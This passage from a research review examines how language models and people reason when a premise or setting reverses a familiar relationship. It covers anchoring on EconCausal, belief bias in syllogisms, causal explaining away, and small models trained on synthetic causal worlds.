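Llama 3.3 70B did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 overall, but 27 points worse on pairs whose labels differed. Qwen3 8B scored 72% overall but got only about one in seven of those pairs right.

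### Anchoring on the finding shown

*Anchoring* means giving an answer closer to an example even where the example doesn't apply. To measure it, Lee and colleagues also gave the models the new setting alone, and the new setting with an unrelated finding.

| What the model saw | Labels agree | Labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| The new setting alone | 83.32% | 55.81% |
| With an unrelated finding | 79.42% | 51.83% |
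| With the related finding | 87.74% | 44.27% |

Where the labels differed, showing the models the related finding lowered their accuracy by 11.54 points, and by 17.26 points in the 50 full reversals. An unrelated finding lowered it by about 4 points, so extra reading explains roughly a third of the 11.54-point loss. The rest must come from what the related finding reported.

Anchoring still accounts for the smaller part of the models' difficulty with disagreeing pairs. Without an example, they scored 27.5 points lower on those pairs than on the others, and the example widened this gap to 43.5 points. Their answers on disagreeing pairs matched the other study's label 28% of the time without the example and 44% with it. So the models often seem to have predicted the other study's result before seeing it.

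Moving towards a related finding can be reasonable, since the labels in a pair agree 70% of the time. A good forecaster would gain accuracy overall by relying on the example when the settings were alike and discounting it when they were not. The models instead lost 0.36 points overall, because their losses on the pairs that disagreed outweighed their gains on the pairs that agreed.

Lee and colleagues tested three false labels for each pair and kept the rest of the prompt the same, which isolates the label's effect. In 49% of cases, a model's answer changed between the false labels. The answers matched the label shown 32% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. In one example, the false label implied that higher government spending reduces output. GPT-5.2 still answered correctly that spending raised output in the new setting, but it attributed the false result to a different monetary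 and fiscal regime instead of questioning the result.

More reasoning did not solve this problem. On samples of 100 items, GPT-5 resisted false labels better with low reasoning effort than with minimal effort. But raising the effort from low to high, or turning on Claude Haiku's extended thinking, lowered accuracy with false labels by an average of 9.7 points. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to find a reason why a false finding might be true.

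### Whether the models remembered the studies

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead could come from memory. Lee and colleagues gave the models 68 findings without their labels and asked them to identify the source papers. Gemini correctly named the title, an author and the journal for 78% of the findings, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% for GPT-5.2. The models that recalled the most papers also tended to do best on disagreeing pairs, though stronger models might do better at both for other reasons.

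Within each model, predictions were not reliably more accurate for papers the model named. For Gemini, this is weak evidence against memory, because it named all but 15 of the papers, leaving too few unnamed ones for a good comparison. A model can also recall a result without being able to name the paper it came from.

A better check on the role of memory uses 101 pairs whose target papers came out after August 2025. Gemini scored 82.2% on these, down from 90.6% on the main set. GPT-5.2 also fell, by 7.6 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 4.9, and the average across all 19 models fell by only 2.6. Memory therefore probably does not explain most of the correct answers. But these are overall scores, and a model can do well overall by copying, so they are weak evidence about memory's role in reversals.

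Three economists, two of whom helped create the benchmark, answered ten of the cross-setting questions each. They got 70.0% right overall and 47.2% right where the labels differed, while the commercial models averaged 68.9% and 36.3% on the same questions. When the finding shown had a false label, the economists scored 23.3% and the commercial models 50.3%. The prompt didn't mention that the label might be wrong, and economists have good reason to trust a published result. The samples are too small to rank people against models, but the results suggest that the questions are hard for experts too.

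### Policies with surprising effects

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tests more directly whether models fail when a real finding contradicts intuition. It uses 40 published policy studies, sorted into obvious, ambiguous and counter-intuitive cases. The finding that extra police reduce crime is classed as ambiguous, though it might seem obvious. One counter-intuitive case is a study in which violent films reduced violent crime because they kept potential offenders in the cinema.

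He gave the cases to GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with five prompts, collecting 8,000 answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious cases but only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. He calls the models' written reasoning "slow talking" instead of slow thinking, and concludes that the models have learned the relevant findings but cannot reason past a wrong intuition.

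On questions that asked for the direction of an effect, the models averaged between 68% and 69% on both the counter-intuitive cases and the others, although the counter-intuitive cases should be harder if wrong intuitions are the main obstacle. The averages are this close partly because one prompt suggested that the policy had made no difference. In an earlier run of 2,400 trials, that prompt lowered accuracy more on the other cases than on the counter-intuitive ones. Step-by-step prompts in the same run brought accuracy to 75% on counter-intuitive cases and about 95% on the other directional ones. Reasoning may well help less where intuition misleads, but only eight counter-intuitive cases had directional questions, so a single case can move that group's average by 12.5 points.

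The other 12 counter-intuitive cases are yes-or-no questions, and the right answer to each is "no". In the earlier run, the models got 98% of yes-or-no questions right. Including these 12 cases would make counter-intuitive findings look easy, because a model that always answered "no" would get all 12 right.

It's also doubtful that the cases contradict an intuition most people share. Three people with training in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the results of all 40 studies. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If the same intuition had misled them, they would have agreed on the wrong answers. Their low agreement suggests that many of the cases are merely uncertain.

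The results for individual models count against a general limit on reasoning. GPT-4.1 got about 43% of the counter-intuitive directional questions right, while GPT-5.2, released less than a year later, got 94.5%. The improvement may come from better reasoning or from more memorized information.

### What the daycare question asks

The Haifa fine is one of He's hardest cases, with 39% of answers correct. The question names the policy and asks what would have happened to lateness if the centres had not introduced it. The possible answers are "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change", and the answer key gives "decrease".

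That answer compares Haifa without the fine to Haifa with the fine, where lateness doubled. But "no significant change" is also defensible if the question is about change over time, because lateness stayed about the same in the four centres that never had a fine.

The wrong answer, "increase", could come from the assumption that fines deter people, so that lateness would rise without one. It could also come from correctly recalling that the fine increased lateness but missing the "not" in the question. In the earlier run, he found that when the right answer to a directional question was "increase", 75% of the errors were "decrease". He took this as a sign of misleading intuitions, but missing the "not" would produce the same errors.

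A model with perfect recall of the study could therefore give any of the three answers. It would be better to ask whether the centres with the fine had more late pickups than the centres without it. This wording compares the two groups directly and avoids a negation, which is easy to miss.

### Whose expectations a finding contradicts

He's list includes, as a counter-intuitive result, the finding that New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage rise did not reduce employment. That finding is unsurprising to someone who favours government intervention in the economy. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) examined how models handle findings that people would predict differently depending on their political outlook.

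The study drew its items from the 10,490 findings already in EconCausal. For each finding, four language models assigned the effect that supporters of intervention would expect and the effect that supporters of free markets would expect. The models' majority votes for the two expected effects differed in 1,056 findings. The published result matched one of the two expectations in 878 of these, with 507 matching the pro-intervention expectation and 371 matching the pro-market expectation.

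Of 20 models, 17 were more accurate on findings where the pro-intervention side was right than on those where the pro-market side was right. Commercial models averaged 72.5% on pro-intervention findings and 64.1% on pro-market ones, while open models averaged 66.1% and 51.9%. After Lee and colleagues matched the two groups of findings by topic and difficulty, the difference across all models was still 9.5 points. The difference was largest in health care, at 20.2 points, and smallest in trade, at 1.0 point.

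They also measured which way the errors leaned:

lean = 100 × (pro-intervention errors − pro-market errors) ÷ all errors

The average was +2.3 for commercial models and +7.3 for open ones, but Claude Opus 4.6 (−10.2) and Gemini 3 Flash (−7.3) had the opposite sign.

These averages slightly understate the lean. A model can make a pro-intervention error only where the pro-intervention side was wrong, which gives it 371 chances, compared with 507 for a pro-market error. A model that erred at the same rate in both directions would therefore score below zero.

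However, a lean need not come from a political preference. Of the 878 published findings, 57.7% favour the pro-intervention side, close to the 59.5% share among the models' answers that matched either side. A model that had learned which results are more common, and guessed accordingly when unsure, would also be more accurate on pro-intervention findings. Either way, its answer about a single policy is less reliable when the less common result is the true one.

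### Strong prior, anchoring or too little context

When a model predicts the wrong sign for a setting, its prior may have been strong enough to override the description, or it may have anchored on an example. The description may also have given too little information to determine the answer, in which case falling back on the prior is sensible.

Thin descriptions probably explain much of the failure on EconCausal. Given only the treatment and outcome, the 19 models predicted 68.0% of the target labels correctly, and adding the description of the setting raised this to 73.6%. Allowing descriptions of 300 words instead of 100 added less than a percentage point. In the government-spending example, the description gives the years, the data and the statistical methods, but little about the conditions that might make spending backfire. The models rarely acknowledged such gaps. When Lee and colleagues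 removed the description and offered "unknown" as an answer, GPT-4o chose it for fewer than 10% of the findings.

The two daycare fines could distinguish between the three explanations. Because the Haifa study is famous, a tester should set it in an invented town and change the amounts. A short description would mention only the centres, the closing time and the fine. A full one would add that parents used to fear losing their child's place, until the notice about the fine convinced them this would never happen. The table shows what a model should predict about late pickups under each explanation.

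| Prompt | Strong prior | Anchoring | Too little context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | Fewer | Either | Either |
| Full description | Fewer | More | More |
| Full description, plus the result from Asnières | Fewer | Fewer | More |

A model that predicts fewer late pickups all three times may not have understood the full description. To check this, the tester should also ask, in a separate conversation, what parents now expect to happen if they are often late. If the model answers that they expect only a fine, it understood the description but did not use it in its predictions.

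## Comparisons with human reasoning from unbelievable premises

A model's reversal gap is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same items. People, unlike the GPT models, did about as well with scrambled alphabets as with the ordinary one. But on the EconCausal questions where the two findings disagreed, economists got fewer than half right. Psychologists have studied how people judge arguments whose conclusions they disbelieve since the 1920s, and the errors they found look much like prior-consistent errors.

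### Belief bias

Suppose that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be. This argument is *valid*, meaning the conclusion has to be true if the premises are, even though most people think the conclusion is false. Someone might instead conclude from the same premises that some addictive things are not cigarettes. That conclusion is true, but the argument for it is invalid, because the premises could still be true in a world where expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

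Both arguments are adapted from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). The researchers gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic premises like these, usually inside a short passage, and asked whether a conclusion followed. The table shows how many students accepted each kind of argument.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
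|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

*Belief bias* is the tendency to accept or reject an argument based on whether its conclusion is believable. In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% when they conflicted, a gap of 65 percentage points. The gap was roughly 40 points in the second experiment and 50 in the third, where the instructions placed more emphasis on what the premises logically required.

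Belief affected the students' answers more when the argument was invalid. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People may check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. Under the second explanation, someone who sees that the premises allow a conclusion but don't require it may feel free to go by belief.

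In most reversal tests, the context determines the answer, so the closest human comparison is with the valid arguments. An unbelievable conclusion lowered the students' accuracy on those arguments by 24 to 46 points.

In the second experiment, 48 of the students also explained their answers aloud. Of the 29 who accepted the valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises. Of the 19 who rejected it, only one did. Most of those who rejected it may therefore never have started from the premises, rather than reasoning from them and making a mistake. However, Evans and colleagues warn that people can make up such explanations afterwards to justify their answers.

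### Declining to reason from a premise

In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had little or no schooling. In *Cognitive Development* (1976), he describes telling them that all bears in the snowy far north are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north and always has snow. When he asked what colour bears are in Novaya Zemlya, some villagers declined to answer because they had never been there. One man said that he had seen only a black bear and that each place has its own animals.

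The psychologist Sylvia Scribner reported similar answers from Kpelle villagers in Liberia in *Modes of Thinking and Ways of Speaking* (1977). One man heard that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer. Asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man, he answered that he didn't know Mr Smith, and that it is hard to answer questions about someone you don't know. In his reply he reasoned soundly from a general rule to a particular case, but he used a rule he could vouch for himself.

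Young children who are told that all cats bark and that Rex is a cat will often answer "no" when asked whether Rex barks. Maria Dias and Paul Harris found that children reason much better when such premises are presented as imaginary. *The effect of make-believe play on deductive reasoning* (1988) introduced them as part of a make-believe game, and *The influence of the imagination on reasoning by young children* (1990) set them on another planet. The inference was the same in every version, so the children's errors with the plain version did not show that they were unable to make it.

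Tests of language models should count refusals to accept the premise separately from failed inferences, because a single accuracy figure can't show how often each occurs. If a model reasons correctly from the premise on 60 of 100 items, disputes it on 25, and accepts it but answers incorrectly on 15, its accuracy is 60% on all items but 80% on the 75 where it accepted the premise.

Multiple-choice questions hide this difference, because a model that rejects the premise that rain stunts wheat in Orrin will choose "bigger", and so will a model that can't make the inference. Testers could copy Dias and Harris by moving Orrin to another planet. If the model then predicts a smaller harvest, it could already make the inference. However, wheat on another planet might really be different, so the new setting also makes the premise easier to believe. Testers could also keep the original setting and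 tell the model to treat the premise as true, which leaves its plausibility unchanged. Comparing the two versions would show how much more the new planet helps than the instruction does.

Instructions do not reliably remove belief bias in people. In one experiment in *Debiasing by instruction* (1994), the bias persisted despite extra instructions about logical necessity, unlike in an earlier experiment by Newstead and colleagues. Refusal to accept the premise is therefore unlikely to fully explain the bias in adults who know they are taking a logic test.

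### Logic problems given to both models and people

For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote three kinds of new problems and gave them to 985 people in the UK and to five models from 2022 or 2023: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, an instruction-trained PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

In the easiest task, the premise stated the reversal outright. Participants completed a sentence that began "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" by choosing whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. People and models both did well, and believability had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy of either.

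On syllogisms like the one about cigarettes, people and all five models were more accurate when logic agreed with belief. People and three of the models were also more sensitive to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, as the Plymouth students had been. The other two, Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2, relied mostly on the content, whether or not the conclusion was believable.

The third task was the *Wason selection task*, a puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Many people choose the D and the 3 instead. They do much better when the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16" and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

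Most people in the new experiment scored no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only on realistic rules. The models generally outperformed people and also did better with realistic rules, though the difference was only marginally significant for two of the five. Rules about letters are arbitrary but not unbelievable, so the task shows that familiar content helps, but not whether rules that contradict prior beliefs would make reasoning worse.

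Syllogisms that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too, even among syllogisms of the same type, and the models were less confident on the ones people took longer to answer. On the card task, people and models made different errors. People most often picked the two cards named in the rule. The models did this less often than people, and more often picked a card like the F, which cannot break the rule whatever is on the back.

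### CounterLogic

The 14-point gap that Joishy and colleagues found is an average over six sets of problems, including CounterLogic, which they built themselves. The first version of their paper, *If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?* (Balappanawar, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2025), introduced CounterLogic. It has 1,800 items, 200 for each of nine forms of argument. Half of the arguments are valid, and half of the items fit what people know about the world.

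One item has two premises. The first is that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and the second is that some aircraft are not planes. It follows that some cars are not vehicles, but a small DeepSeek model repeatedly answered that there are no such cars. When the researchers swapped the words "cars" and "vehicles", the logic stayed the same but the conclusion became true, and the model correctly answered that some vehicles are not cars.

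The gap in accuracy between believable and unbelievable content varied greatly between sets. On valid arguments in CounterLogic, the models averaged 76% with believable content and 71% with unbelievable content. On a set of syllogisms, they averaged 96% and 68%, a gap of about 27 points. The first version of the paper gave 27 points as the average gap for all six sets, but in the revised tables that figure matches only the syllogisms. Four of the sets used the models' own judgements to classify conclusions as believable or not, which makes the 14-point average gap harder to interpret.

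The models' average gap of 27 points is near the lower end of the range for the Plymouth students on valid arguments. The comparison is rough because the items were different, but it shows that the average gap was not unusually large by human standards. The gap varied widely between models. Qwen 2.5 7B had a gap of 60 points on the syllogisms, while the two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1, had gaps of 0 and 1.

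In a post with the same title, Kumaraguru (2026), one of the researchers, attributes the problem to a failure of "belief inhibition", meaning that the models cannot set aside what they know. But the models scored highest on believable syllogisms, lower on syllogisms about nonsense words, where they had no belief to set aside, and lowest on unbelievable ones. Belief therefore seems to raise scores when it agrees with the logic and lower them when it does not. In *Necessity, possibility and belief*, Evans, Handley and Harper made a similar comparison in people, who rejected unbelievable conclusions more often than neutral ones.

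Asking first, in a separate message, whether the conclusion was true halved the average gap and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. On the syllogisms, the gap fell from 27 points to 11.

On CounterLogic, by contrast, the extra question hardly changed the gap between believable and unbelievable items. Accuracy on valid arguments rose by 5 or 6 points for both kinds. But half the arguments are invalid, and accuracy on the whole set rose by only about 1 point, so the models must have become 3 or 4 points worse at rejecting invalid arguments. Part of the apparent gain in reasoning therefore came from answering "yes" more often.

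The first question may have worked by making clear that the tester knew the conclusion was false, much as setting the problem on another planet did for the children. If so, putting both questions in one prompt should have worked too, but it produced no improvement. The model apparently had to answer the factual question before it was given the argument, and it is still unclear why.

### Two possible causes of one effect

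Logic problems have a fixed right answer, but the answers to some causal problems depend partly on what the reasoner assumes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared how people and more than 20 models judge causes in such problems.

Suppose that heavy rain and a burst pipe can each flood a cellar. If the cellar is flooded and the pipe turns out to be sound, heavy rain becomes more likely. If the pipe has burst, there is less reason to suspect rain. This drop in suspicion is called *explaining away*. For two causes A and B and an effect E, its size is

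P(A | E, not B) − P(A | E, B).

If rain and burst pipes occur independently and nobody has looked in the cellar, learning whether a pipe has burst should not change the estimated chance of rain. If the estimate does change, this is called a *Markov violation*.

Dettki and colleagues used 48 New York undergraduates' judgements on 11 questions of this kind about the economy, the weather and society. The students' explaining away was only about 0.1, and they tended to treat one cause as evidence of the other, which is a Markov violation. Most models showed much stronger explaining away and few or no Markov violations, so training on human writing had evidently not given them these habits.

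The students' answers were not necessarily mistakes, because the questions gave no probabilities. To compare the assumptions behind the answers, Dettki and colleagues fitted a formula to each set of judgements. When both causes are present, the formula is

P(E | A, B) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

where b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect, and m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two stated causes. An absent cause drops out of the product. Most models' answers fitted strong stated causes and little else, while the students' answers left more room for causes that nobody had mentioned.

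Those assumptions change how much explaining away is reasonable. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If the stated causes always work and nothing else floods cellars, the probability that it rained, given a flooded cellar, is 1 when the pipe is sound and 0.5 when it has burst. The amount of explaining away is the difference, 0.5. If each cause works 60% of the time and b is 30%, the two probabilities are 0.71 and 0.55, and the difference is about 0.15. Someone who remembers that blocked drains also flood cellars should therefore give answers closer to the students'.

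The Markov violations look harder to defend, but the prompt's wording may partly explain them. In the sample prompt, each cause "can independently bring about" the effect, which does not rule out the two causes tending to occur together, as heavy rain and burst pipes might in a bad winter.

Dettki and colleagues replaced the names of the causes and effects with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" to remove the familiar content. In other versions, they added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same pattern of answers across all versions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was less stable unless it reasoned step by step first. No people answered these versions, so the study cannot show whether models depend on familiar content more or less than people do. None of the stories was designed to reverse an expected relationship.

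### Soup on the table

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found much closer agreement between people and models. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes and asked which of two words best completed each one. In one scene, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder", but people and models often chose "warmer". Both did well when the soup was on the stove.

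People answered correctly 71% of the time. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, scored 61%, but its answers were the most similar to people's of any model. Its preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across question types. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, and their answers were less like people's because these models avoided many of the errors people made.

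Small changes in content had large effects. When the drink on the table was coffee, 79% of people answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when the scene had stew instead. People in a second group who got a question wrong were likely to get it wrong again when it came up later, so inattention doesn't explain this kind of error well.

"Warmer" may be a reasonable answer for stew. Readers expect a story to mention things for a reason, and people usually cook stew in a pot on the stove, so readers may have assumed that Ali was about to heat it. The question also didn't offer "about the same temperature", which is the best answer if the stew has been on the table for hours. But if readers did assume a stove, that supports the researchers' main point that people answer by matching the scene to familiar ones. Coffee on a table does not suggest a stove, so people kept to what the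 text stated.

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of these answers inside the models. *Attention heads* are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads responded more to details that should not matter, such as whether Ali is near a painting or a mountain, and others to relations that do matter, such as north and south. Switching off the first kind in Gemma 4 12B made its answers less like people's much faster than switching off the second kind did. The pattern held on average across the 15 models they examined most closely.

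This is good evidence that those models' human-like answers depend on the specific content of a scene. The evidence about people is weaker because it comes only from their answers, and two systems can give the same answers by different means. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people and models may also have more abstract knowledge of how the world works. They could not look inside GPT-5.2, so the results do not show how the more accurate models avoided the errors.

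A difference in task may explain why the two 2026 studies appear to conflict. Dettki and colleagues stated every causal link, so a model could do well by following the text closely. Studdiford and Lupyan left the links unstated, so a reader had to use everyday knowledge to decide which facts the scene implied. The difference in results could also come from the models tested. In the second study, the more accurate models were also less like people.

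### What shared errors can and cannot show

If people and a model fail on the same items, those failures alone do not prove that the model does not reason, unless they prove the same of people. Shared failures are also a reason to check the items, because a question that most adults get "wrong" may depend on an assumption the tester never stated.

A model's wrong answer is still wrong when people make the same error. Someone who asks what follows from a premise about Orrin's rain wants the correct inference, regardless of what students would have answered. There is also no single human score for a model to match. People who took longest on the card task did better, and according to Lampinen and colleagues, even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the arbitrary versions right in an earlier study. Luria's villagers and the Plymouth students would have given very different baselines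 for the same syllogism.

Similar errors can also have different origins. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model may have copied belief bias from people's faulty arguments in its training text, or may have learned, as people do, that believable conclusions are usually true, which is useful both in ordinary life and for predicting ordinary text. If copying is the cause, a model trained only on sound arguments should not show the bias, whereas under the second explanation it still should, as long as most of the conclusions in the text are believable. Testing this requires control over the training text.

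## Models trained under controlled conditions and measurements inside models

Outside testers don't know exactly what a commercial model memorised, so they can only estimate the prior that a reversal has to overcome. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models on data they generated themselves. Others use models with public weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and measure what happens inside them as they answer.

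### A small model that knows only invented facts

Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right only about half the time when a premise contradicted common sense. They suspected that the companies' later training was partly responsible, because it rewards factual answers. To remove that influence, they trained small models from scratch on a randomly generated network of facts. Pairs of facts could be combined into two-step conclusions, much as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is in France" imply that the Eiffel Tower is in France. The models saw all the facts but only some of the two-step conclusions, and training continued until they could work out conclusions they had never seen.

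The researchers then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a narrower task. Each question now came with one of three kinds of changed premise. The table shows the researchers' own example questions.

| What the premise changes | Question | Right answer | Answer copied from the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first step | If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | Spain |
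| The second step | If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | Italy | Italy |
| Neither step | If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France | Canada |

The model soon learned to repeat the place named in the premise, which is always right when the premise changes the second step, but its accuracy on those questions later declined. It never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though a third of its training questions had irrelevant premises, so fine-tuning had not taught it to recognise when a premise mattered.

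Yamin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can damage stored knowledge. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors, because a model they fine-tuned to write out both steps of ordinary questions reached 100%. But a model that answers "Canada" may have lost the fact that Paris is in France, or may still have it but copy the premise. Asking where the Eiffel Tower is without giving a premise would distinguish the two.

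Mixing the same kind of question into the first stage of training worked much better. Accuracy on the worst of the three kinds approached 100%, and it rose faster when a special marker identified the hypothetical questions. Yamin and colleagues warn that this mixing can harm performance on factual tasks, a serious drawback in a model that people consult for facts.

The small models' failure partly matches what happened when the researchers fine-tuned larger models on questions about real causes. Llama 3.1 8B too got worse at ignoring irrelevant premises, but GPT-4o got better. The invented network's premises replace one entity with another and never turn a helpful effect into a harmful one, so the task is simpler than a reversal.

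### The right size with the wrong sign

*Interventional data* come from setting a variable to a chosen value, and *observational data* from recording values as they occur. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, used artificial worlds to test whether a model trained on more interventional data becomes better at judging what causes what, as one might expect. Each test world was built with a Simpson reversal, in which a hidden common cause made X and Y negatively correlated even though X itself raised Y.

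A model with 25.7 million parameters read four records from a world and predicted Y for five settings of X, from −1 to 1. Xun fitted a line through the five predictions. An upward slope means the model got the direction of the effect right.

The first experiment used only observational records, and Xun raised the share of interventional examples in training from 0 to 100%. The average size of the slope grew from 0.169 to 0.384, but its sign stayed negative, like the correlation in the records. The model got the sign right in 20% to 50% of worlds, with no upward trend.

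The model had little chance of doing better. Four observational records cannot reveal a hidden cause, and following the correlation was a sensible guess because it had the same direction as the effect for most pairs of variables in the training worlds. A fairer test gives the model some evidence about the effect, so Xun trained further models with interventions on X among the records. The table shows results for 50 worlds, with fully interventional training in every case.

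| Records the model reads | Right sign | Nearly flat | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The records are noisy enough that even a perfect reader would get the sign wrong in four or five worlds, so the model that read only interventions made about as few sign errors as possible. The model that read both kinds of record got the sign wrong in 19 worlds, even though its records contained the evidence it needed.

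Each row of the table comes from a separately trained model, so the difference might come from what the models had learned. To check, Xun varied the input to the model trained on both kinds of record. Given four interventions, it got the sign right in 31 of 37 worlds with one observation, 22 with two, and 17 with four. In a similar comparison, replacing the observed values with zeros raised the number of correct signs from 16 to 25 out of 33. This is good evidence that the model could use interventions, and that the accompanying observations stopped it from doing so.

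The effect was positive in every world behind the figure of 41 out of 50, so a model could get the sign right by always predicting a positive effect. Xun found this habit when testing the models on worlds adapted from the CLadder questions, where about 96% of their predictions were positive even though the true effect was negative. After retraining on worlds with effects of both signs, the model given only interventions recovered 74% of the true slope on average, so it could infer the sign from the evidence. The model given both kinds of record now predicted a nearly flat line. On the CLadder worlds, the tendency to predict positive effects remained after this retraining.

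### Whether training overwrote an early success

Xun also suggests, based on two individual training runs, that models learn early in training what an intervention means and later forget it. In one run, the model read only observations. A score that is positive when the model treats an intervention differently from an observation fell from +0.20 after 2,000 training steps to −0.19 after 20,000. One plausible reason is that the correlation gives the right direction for most training questions, so further training could strengthen the model's reliance on it.

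In the other run, the model read both observations and interventions. Its slope went from 17% of the true value to −27% over the last four evaluations, but the score stayed positive, so the two runs do not show the same loss. Repeats of this second kind of run with different random starting points differed in score by about 0.5, which is more than the whole decline in the first run. The idea that the model learns early and then overwrites what it learned is a hypothesis worth testing on many runs. The evidence is stronger that observations do harm, since three repeats gave almost identical counts of right and wrong signs.

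### Questions that punish reliance on wording

Xun's models followed correlations between numbers, but a language model can also follow correlations between wording and answers. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) is a test designed so that models relying on wording will fail. It uses pairs of similar questions about the same three events with opposite answers. For example, one question asks whether rising umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and its partner asks whether the monsoon will cause both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test, so a model that gives similar questions the same answer will get the test question wrong.

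The form of the question doesn't help either, because in other pairs the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. Those pairs involve events such as typing practice, typing speed and a city's budget week.

Wang, Zhu and Li trained Llama 3.2 3B in several ways and tested it on 1,000 questions about each of three causal structures. In the table, a common cause is one event, such as the monsoon, that causes two others. A chain is one event that causes a second, which causes a third, and a common effect is one event with two separate causes.

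| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning steps, then answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps that training gradually stops rewarding | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang, Zhu and Li attribute the low scores after answer-only training to the model relying on wording. But a model that always copied the answer of a question's training partner would score 0%, and this one did at least as well as guessing. It had learned little of use, rather than learning this shortcut. The gains from reasoning steps are also hard to interpret, because the steps describe how the three events are connected and the test asks about the same events. The model may have memorised the connections instead of learning to reason about causes.

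They also inserted irrelevant sentences before the reasoning steps in the training data. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points with ordinary reasoning steps, and by 9 points when training gradually stopped rewarding the steps. That method drops the earliest words first, starting with the irrelevant sentences, so accuracy may have fallen less partly because the model never had to learn them.

The right answers in CausalFlip mostly agree with common sense (practice does improve typing, and umbrella sales do not block roads), so it does not test whether a model can overcome its prior. Instead, a similar question in the fine-tuning data points to the wrong answer.

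### Working out what would have happened

The question about what a particular wet field would have yielded with less rain, in the first section, has a numerical version that small models can learn. In Miller, Schölkopf and Guo's *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence* (2025), each outcome follows y = bx + u, where b is the effect of x and u covers everything else about the case. The model reads a list of pairs of x and y that share the same b. It then has to predict what y would have been in one of those cases if x had been x′. Since u stays the same, the answer is

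y′ = y + b(x′ − x).

For the wet field, this formula gives the same 10.8 tonnes as the earlier calculation. The model is never told b, so it has to estimate b from the other pairs and then carry over what was peculiar to the chosen case.

A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) came close to the lowest possible error once it had enough pairs to read. Spreading its eight attention heads over eight layers worked better than putting them all in one, which makes sense for a task with several steps. Without attention, the transformer could not use the earlier pairs, so it learned nothing. Three older types of network without attention also learned the task, though less accurately, so the task doesn't require a transformer.

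More varied training data reduced the error, including when the test data came from a different distribution. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo also had networks predict, with some success, how predator and prey populations would have developed from a different starting point. These results are encouraging for counterfactual arithmetic, but they don't test what happens when the correct answer contradicts a familiar relationship, because the numbers don't represent anything familiar. The experiments also had no hidden common causes, the source of the trouble in Xun's worlds.

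In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) ask models to make the same kind of inference about computer programs. One program takes a number x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If x is more than 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program returned 23 when x was 20, and the model has to work out what it would have returned if x had been 10. Only r = 3 could have produced 23, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. In an easier version of each question, the model is told r and only has to run the program.

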